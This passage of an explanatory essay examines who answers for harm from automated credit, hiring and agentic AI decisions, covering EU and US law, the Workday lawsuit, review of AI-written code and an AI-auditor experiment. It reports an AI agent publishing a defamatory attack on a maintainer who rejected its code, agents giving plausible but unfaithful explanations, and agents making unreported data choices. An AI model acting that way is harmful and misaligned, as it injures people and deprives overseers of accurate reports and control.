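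Marta is left with Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of that law. Companies have to keep personal data accurate, and the zero was inaccurate. A company involved in the unlawful processing avoids paying only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. If both companies are responsible for the same processing, Marta can claim the full amount from either, and they can then divide the cost between themselves. She would still have to prove that the breach caused her to pay the extra €600, and few people would go to court for that amount.

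### The American refusal letter

An American lender would have had to give Marta reasons without waiting for her to complain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that refuses a completed application must write to the applicant within 30 days. The letter must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the position that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to explain.

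The regulation's sample form lists "length of employment" as one of its reasons. Marta had worked in her trade for eleven years, so if she had received a letter giving that reason, she would have known at once that something was wrong. Most of the checks inside her bank could not have achieved as much, and the letter would have cost only the price of a stamp. She would not have learned about the zero from it, but she would have known what to ask about.

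A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender relied on a report from a credit reporting agency. The lender must name the agency and, if it used a credit score, disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The lender must also tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. SCHUFA also argued in Luxembourg that the lender, not the agency, makes the decision, and it lost. The American rule harms applicants less than it could, because the lender must give its own reasons.

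US federal law gives rejected job applicants no general right to a letter explaining why they were rejected. New York City's hiring audits don't explain individual rejections either. An applicant who suspects that software discriminated against them may have to sue to find out how it works.

### Can a vendor answer as the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and got none. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he argues that Workday can be liable as the employers' agent, rather than as his prospective employer, for tools with a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantaged a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

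American discrimination law was written with employers in mind, so whether an applicant can sue a vendor depends largely on how a court classifies it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's claims to go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court did not accept that Workday was an "employment agency", since nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates for employers. But the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The judge distinguished this from software that applies an employer's own criteria by rote.

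That is close to the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. Both courts looked at how much of the choice the vendor's product determined, and neither thought it was enough that another company had the final word. One argument against going this far is that an employer knows what a job requires and sets up the tool, and a vendor that has to answer for thousands of employers' choices may raise its prices or stop selling useful products. On the other hand, if the same tool rejects someone at 100 companies, each company sees one unsuccessful candidate, and only the vendor can see the pattern.

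In May 2025 the judge provisionally certified the age discrimination claims as a collective action, which may cover millions of applicants. People aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), an announcement by the law firm Wiggins Childs. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held the same, but the California district court hearing Mobley's case decided the opposite in 2017.

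The most important ruling since then came on 22 June 2026. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026), the judge rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California's employment law should depend on whether its customers were liable. Under an earlier decision of the state's supreme court, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The judge also rejected the objection that the plaintiffs were applying California law to people elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. If that reading survives, an applicant in Ohio could sue a Californian vendor under Californian law without first winning a case against each employer.

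The judge removed the plaintiffs' new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and their new theory that treated Workday as an employer because it uses such tools to hire its own staff. Both went beyond the changes the court had allowed.

After that order, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that the company had to face the California claims as well as the continuing federal ones. No court has decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone. More than three years after Mobley sued, judges have ruled mainly on whether the plaintiffs may try to prove discrimination. They have also ruled on how much of Workday's bias testing and applicant data the plaintiffs may see, since the plaintiffs cannot prove much without it.

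### Why the duty and the evidence are in different firms

Specialisation explains a good deal of this. A regional bank may not have enough past loans to build a good model, but a vendor that serves fifty banks does. The vendor may rent computing power, buy employment data from a broker and use another company's language model to read documents. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that no single company produces the result in such arrangements, because it depends on all of them working together. Each company can see its immediate suppliers and customers but little beyond them, so the bank might not know that the broker exists. Cobbe et al. call this limit the "accountability horizon".

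The people who build the components may also think somebody else should deal with any harm. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many did not see the questions in ethical guidelines as theirs to answer, or felt unable to answer them. Widder and Nafus connect this with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. An engineer who works on one part can easily see its social effects as the responsibility of whoever comes before or after them in the chain.

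The engineers are right that someone who writes a general routine for filling in missing values can't know that a lender will use it on self-employed electricians. But the writer does know that the routine replaces blanks with zeros, and can say so prominently in the documentation. The lender knows who the applicants are and can ask what happens to blanks. Neither needs to understand the whole chain to prevent Marta's refusal, as long as each gives the other the missing fact.

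Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation has a duty to explain, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence. Companies that connect to an outside AI service commonly log what they sent and what came back, but often not the model version, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. The supplier may also have updated the model since. Marta's bank could have a perfect record of sending a blank and receiving a 23, and still be unable to explain the result.

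Cen, Gailmard and colleagues published a map of the wider industry in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026). They started with 36 developers of large models and searched for public documents about them, such as news articles and press releases. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organisations, such as who supplies or invests in whom. The map draws on more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and covers about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 if those that rarely appear are left out. Each organisation is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first supplies something the second depends on.

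Cen and colleagues consider such mapping a necessary step towards accountability, because it can show where regulation would be most effective. If hundreds of vendors depend on one model, for example, a regulator can learn more by questioning its developer than by questioning each vendor. The map is less useful to an individual. It leaves out private deals and covers the largest developers best, so it may well omit a small firm that sells scores to regional banks. Even a complete map would show only that the vendor supplied the bank, but Marta needs to know what happened to her form on 12 March.

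### Would contracts close the gap?

The EU's main answer is to make companies agree in advance what they will tell each other. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments explicitly include AI models among those components and make breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported in the spring that lawmakers wanted to extend these duties to developers of general-purpose models and make them enforceable.

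However, a company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. Marta's bank would do this if it used a general office assistant to score borrowers. The assistant's developer would then have to give the bank technical documentation and access for testing, and disclose known limitations and ways the system fails. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the developer owes none of this if it has expressly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

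A developer shouldn't have to support a use it has genuinely ruled out. But an exclusion is easy to write, so it could become standard wording in every licence. Banks that ignored it would have no right to learn the weaknesses of the system they were using. A regulator could discourage routine exclusions by refusing to honour them when the developer's sales staff were promoting the product to lenders.

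These agreements exist so that the provider can comply with the Act, mostly by showing that the system as a whole is sound. They don't have to cover Marta's individual case, and she can't enforce them because she isn't a party. The duty to make a written agreement also doesn't apply between the vendor and the bank, where her question gets stuck, so the bank has to rely on the vendor's instructions for use and whatever else it has negotiated.

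To answer her, a bank would need more specific terms in its contract with the vendor. The vendor would have to send the main reasons with every score, and keep the inputs and model version it used for as long as a customer could bring a claim. It would also have to warn the bank before changing the model, answer questions about individual applicants within a fixed time, and rerun an old decision if a regulator asked. A large bank could probably get all this, but a small one buying from a dominant supplier will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may recommend model contract terms under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which small customers could cite when negotiating. But these terms would be voluntary, and would cover providers and their suppliers, not banks as deployers.

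Contracts are also less suited to long chains. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the fixed roles in the Act. If a supplier's supplier holds the fact Marta needs, the request has to pass through several agreements, any of which may lack the right clause. Suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models don't need an agreement. That exemption is reasonable, since a volunteer shouldn't have to negotiate with every bank that downloads their code, and the bank or vendor can inspect the code for itself.

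American credit scoring suggests that a duty to the applicant can work better than a duty between companies. Lenders there have to give reasons for refusing credit, so they would have little use for a score without reasons. This gives vendors a commercial incentive to supply them, and credit scores commonly come with codes for the main factors that lowered the score. The vendor doesn't need to reveal its formula to the lender.

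But a reason code is only the vendor's account of its own model. The explanation CK received, that her data had "equal weighting", didn't match the result. Somebody with the power to inspect the model has to check a sample of these explanations against what the model did. The applicant can't do that, and in most cases neither can the bank.

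## Who answers when AI agents do the analysis?

A person wrote the rule that turned Marta's blank into a zero, whether her bank built its model or bought it, but an AI agent could have written it. Suppose the bank's analyst gives an agent the loan records and types, "Clean these and build a model that predicts default." Twenty minutes later the agent returns a trained model, some test results and a two-page summary. The training software couldn't handle missing values, so the agent has filled the blanks in "months in current job" with zeros.

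### A choice the analyst never saw

In the original case the analyst knew about the zeros and could have explained them, but with an agent doing the analysis, nobody at the bank knows about them. The agent may have made 300 small choices, of which the summary mentions perhaps ten. If a careful reader needs two minutes to understand each choice, checking them all would take ten hours. Earlier jobs are a poor guide to the choices the summary leaves out, because the same instructions can lead to a different analysis on the next run.

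The bank's records may be better than before. An agent works by issuing commands, and software can save them all, so the code that inserted the zeros is probably in a log. An analyst working in a spreadsheet might have left no trace. But a log is useful only if someone has a reason to open it, and nobody did until Marta complained. Asking the agent why it chose zero is not much use either, because it will give a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with how it came to write the code.

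Agents can also pass work to other agents. Nguyen and colleagues warn that when sub-agents start further sub-agents, the chain can grow faster than anyone can trace it. The bank's agent might tell a sub-agent to return a table with no missing values. The sub-agent does so, and the main agent builds the model from a table in which applicants like Marta appear to have just started work. Both agents have followed their instructions. The analyst and the data scientist misunderstood each other in much the same way, but they attended meetings, where colleagues could notice a mistake. Max's colleagues at DeepNetwork learned in a meeting that he was about to delete the high earners.

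If the agent also sends out the refusals, the bank loses the loan officer, the last person who could phone Marta. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, distinguishes AI that assists a worker who still decides from AI that makes a decision the worker must then explain. It uses the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the position of workers who remain and still answer for outcomes after the power to decide has moved to the AI system.

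Companies already use agents for this kind of work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) includes case studies of insurance claims processing and of data analysis and visualisation. But nobody seems to have followed an agent's analysis inside a company as closely as Passi and Jackson followed the projects at DeepNetwork, and the nearest evidence comes from other workplaces.

*DataWeave* (2026) reports that journalists who used an AI system to explore datasets regularly inspected its queries and intermediate results before accepting an answer. When the system delegated more of the work to agents, the steps it took through the data became less predictable. Journalists expect to defend their figures in public, so they may check more than an analyst with a deadline would. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an earlier study of 22 analysts who checked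 AI-generated work. Those comfortable with code read the code, while others relied on plain-language explanations or went back to the original data. At Marta's bank, going back to the original data would have been the better check, because it is easy to compare a blank on the form with a zero in the table.

Software developers have more experience supervising agents. In interviews from the summer of 2025, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers planned work with their agents and listed actions the agents were not allowed to take. Afterwards, they used shortcuts to review the work well enough, because a full review was impractical.

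### Who reads twice as much code?

A data pipeline is mostly code, so a software company can show what happens to review when AI writes most of the code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It counts pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

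The average active developer made 21.2 of these a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The tools caused only part of the increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

The total number of changes grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68 per cent of changes, down from 89 per cent, and AI systems reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. The table combines the shares reviewed by people with the growth in volume, starting from 100 changes.

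| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person had looked at rose ninefold, and approvals without comment nearly tripled. The record of such an approval looks the same whether it followed an hour of careful reading or a single click.

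The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is encouraging, but a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a mistake. These measures would have missed the zeros at Marta's bank, because nobody noticed them before she complained. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

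The study covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, where developers chose when to start using the tools. Elsewhere, output might rise less and reviewers might keep up. But the company's measure of success could mislead managers anywhere, because it counted merged changes, which reflected the extra output but not the loss of human review.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. The advance decision matters most for accountability because a board or regulator can question it. For example, they can ask a manager why a written rule lets changes to internal test code skip review. If the same code goes unread because a reviewer ran out of time, nobody has made a decision that they can be asked to explain.

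Developers don't put all the blame on AI. In a November 2026 survey, *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), 86 per cent of those who used coding agents agreed that a failure could come from AI error, human error or both, as did 77 per cent of those who didn't use them. Finding the actual cause of a failure is harder than agreeing on the possible ones, and companies may also give that job to AI.

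### Can an AI auditor find the fault?

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested whether a language model could trace a fault through a chain of agents by reading their reports. Six agents each handled one step of an invented supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving the goods at a shop. In half the runs, Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, either a figure that contradicted earlier ones or a missing document. Each faulty run had a matching run that was identical except for the fault.

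Each agent could see only what its own company would see. It reported whether it had noticed a problem and, if so, what kind of problem it was, which step it suspected the problem had begun at, and what evidence it had. A different language model, the auditor, then read the reports and tried to identify the step at fault.

Arslan also varied who was responsible for flagging faults. Arslan told some agents that this duty was their own and could not be passed on, and told others that all the companies shared it. One, three or six companies ran the six steps. In a preregistered plan, Arslan predicted that shared responsibility would do more damage as the number of companies grew. The results, from 345,600 requests to each of two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, did not support the prediction.

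A later, exploratory analysis did find that agents with individual responsibility were better at telling faulty runs from clean ones, by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference stayed about the same however many companies there were. GPT-4.1 Mini's improvement was clear only with the most emphatic of three wordings. When similar wording concerned paperwork instead of faults, individual responsibility made both models worse. A bank should not expect to solve much by telling each agent that it is personally responsible.

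The auditor mostly passed on what the agents had reported. In 7,996 clean runs in which every agent reported no problem, it never alleged a fault. That was the right answer, so it doesn't prove that the auditor would miss a fault the agents had missed. The runs with false alarms are better evidence. When an agent wrongly reported a problem in a clean run, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini's chains and 62.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5's. With the Claude chains, it named a company more often after a false alarm than in runs that really were faulty (40.4 per cent).

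Arslan traced much of the problem to one line in the reports, "Suspected origin: step N". Removing only that line changed how often the auditor found the true origin:

| Agents in the chain | Did any agent suspect the right step? | Auditor correct with the line | Auditor correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
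| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

When the agents were wrong, an auditor that read their suspicions found the true origin far less often than the 20 per cent expected from guessing at random among the five possible steps. The same auditor reached 60.3 per cent when it worked from the original documents of the GPT-4.1 Mini runs. More capable auditors had the same weakness. In a sample of these runs, GPT-5 found the true origin in 5 per cent of cases with the line giving the agents' suspicions and 28.1 per cent without it.

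Removing the line can make results worse, because the agents' suspicions are useful when they are right. With GPT-4.1 Mini, removal gains about 41 points when every agent is wrong and loses about 15 when one is right. It therefore improves results overall only if all the agents miss the true origin in more than about 26 per cent of runs, since 0.26 × 41 and 0.74 × 15 are both roughly 11. The loss largely disappeared when Arslan repeated the test with an invented chain of software suppliers, so the break-even point depends on the setting.

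These were simulations with planted faults, and the agents in the chains were small models that newer ones have overtaken. The experiment with the deleted line was also exploratory, although its result held up with other auditors and in the software setting. It suggests an easy precaution. Arslan recommends keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a company can withhold the conclusions from whoever does the checking. If the agent at Marta's bank reports that it has "resolved all missing values", an auditor that reads only the report has no way to detect a mistake. The auditor also needs Marta's form and the figures the model used.

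### An agent whose operator nobody could find

Investigators at the bank would at least know whose agent it was. When an AI agent published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh's character in February 2026, he did not know who owned it. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He had rejected a code change from the agent, which used an account called MJ Rathbun, and it then researched him and published the attack. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people operate agents on their own machines.

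In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh uses activity data to show that the attack on him appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent worked day and night. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. Nguyen and colleagues report that about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had come across the agent's blog before his.

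According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". Nguyen and colleagues report that nobody could identify the operator for over a week. Shambaugh counted six days before the operator came forward, but the statement was anonymous, so he still had nobody to hold to account.

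In their defence, the operator said they had barely been involved. They had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and blog about it. When it reported comments from other people, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. A file describing the agent's personality included an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down". The operator did not know when that line was added to the file, which the agent could edit. They had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

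Shambaugh thinks it 75 per cent likely that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI (The Shamblog). These are the victim's own estimates, and no outsider has seen the agent's full logs. The operator bears some responsibility in either of the first two cases. Someone who gives an agent a blog and a combative personality, and tells it not to ask before replying to people, can foresee that it may insult somebody, even if they can't foresee whom. Thompson applies the same foreseeability test to executives whose staff make mistakes. The operator also left the agent running after the attack, when the harm had already happened.

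Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable and let people trace an agent to its owner. Liability would achieve little without tracing, since a victim cannot sue an unknown person. Companies could have a smaller version of the same problem. If an employee sets up an agent under a shared account and then leaves, the company may find the agent's actions in its logs but nobody who knows what the agent was for.

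### What American bank examiners look for

SR 26-2 leaves out AI agents, but the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued on 4 November 2026, covers them. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, not for machines that surpass human intelligence.

A bank could tighten its controls on an AI agent as the possible consequences of the agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests classifying a system by those consequences, by how much agency the bank has given it, and by how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, since a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

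An invented comparison shows how this might work at Marta's bank:

| What the agent does | Consequence of an error | Agency transferred | Likely controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a monthly report on defaults | Staff correct a figure | Little | The author checks the draft |
| Cleans data and builds the credit model | Wrongful refusals for a whole group | Considerable | Independent tests, and a person approves each rule for missing data |
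| Refuses applicants without a loan officer | Wrongful refusals, with nobody to notice | Nearly all | All of these, plus live monitoring and a way to stop the agent |

Unlike SR 26-2, the OCC's framework covers more than the financial effect on the bank. The OCC lists the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed among the relevant factors, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank that followed the framework would find it harder to dismiss small loans to the self-employed as immaterial.

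Under the framework, the board and senior managers may also name an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, supported by a complete inventory. Before an agent starts work, the bank may write down its purpose, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what it can do, and when a person must review or suspend it. If an agent runs under supervision without approval of each step, the supervisor should have the "practical ability to intervene", in Morrison Foerster's summary, which someone watching 300 choices in twenty minutes lacks.

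The framework sets no enforceable requirements and often uses "may" and "could". Banks can still use it to anticipate what examiners are likely to ask, and a bank that has named no owner for an agent will find those questions hard to answer. In a small example of the same omission, the OCC discloses in a footnote that AI helped to prepare the framework and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved it, without naming the human.

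### Should the organisation that uses an agent always answer?

The simplest rule would hold the organisation that deploys an agent accountable for everything the agent does. The FCA's position on British financial firms is close to this. The organisation chose to use the agent, decides what it can access and can switch it off. It also stands to lose money and, if it is a bank, its licence.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, explain why this may not be enough. No one person controls every step that leads to an agent's action, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law was written for human decisions made one after another. When something goes wrong, they write, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". But they object to using an agent's "autonomous" behaviour as an explanation, because people chose its goals, set its permissions and authorised its use.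 For example, if an agent deletes a company's database, someone had given it permission to do so.

The two halves of their argument are consistent if we distinguish causing a harm from having to answer for it. A model developer, a software author and an employee may all have contributed to the deletion, but the company that owns the database can say who granted the permission. If a hidden defect in the model caused the deletion, the company can try to recover its costs from the developer. Having to answer for the deletion may be hard on a small business that had no means of finding the defect, but it would be harder on a customer in Marta's position, who didn't choose the agent and can't inspect it.

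This rule would still be needed if agents themselves had a part in accountability. Cranefield and Oren describe four remedies that people expect when a service fails them: correction of the error, compensation, a sanction for whoever was responsible, and a guarantee that it won't happen again. An agent at Marta's bank could rescore her application, and perhaps search for other applicants with blank forms and propose a better rule. But it could not pay her or lose a licence, so only the bank can supply all four remedies.

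Nguyen and colleagues claim, based on tests with OpenClaw, that some configurations leave nobody able to answer for what an agent does. The claim is most convincing when the deployer is hidden. For days, Shambaugh could not find the agent's operator and had nobody to complain to. But the operator existed throughout and could have come forward at any time. A duty to register agents, or a platform rule that ties each account to a verified person, would have given him someone to question. Neither would cover everyone who runs an open-source agent at home, so some victims would still have nobody to pursue, as happens with anonymous harassment by people.

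Inside a bank, the harder problem is explaining what the agent did. The bank can apologise to Marta and pay her even if no employee can explain why the agent chose zero, or even knows that it did. A regulator could treat the missing explanation as a failing in itself, whatever the agent had done. The bank would then have a reason to test an agent's choices before using them, and to keep agents away from decisions its staff could not reconstruct.
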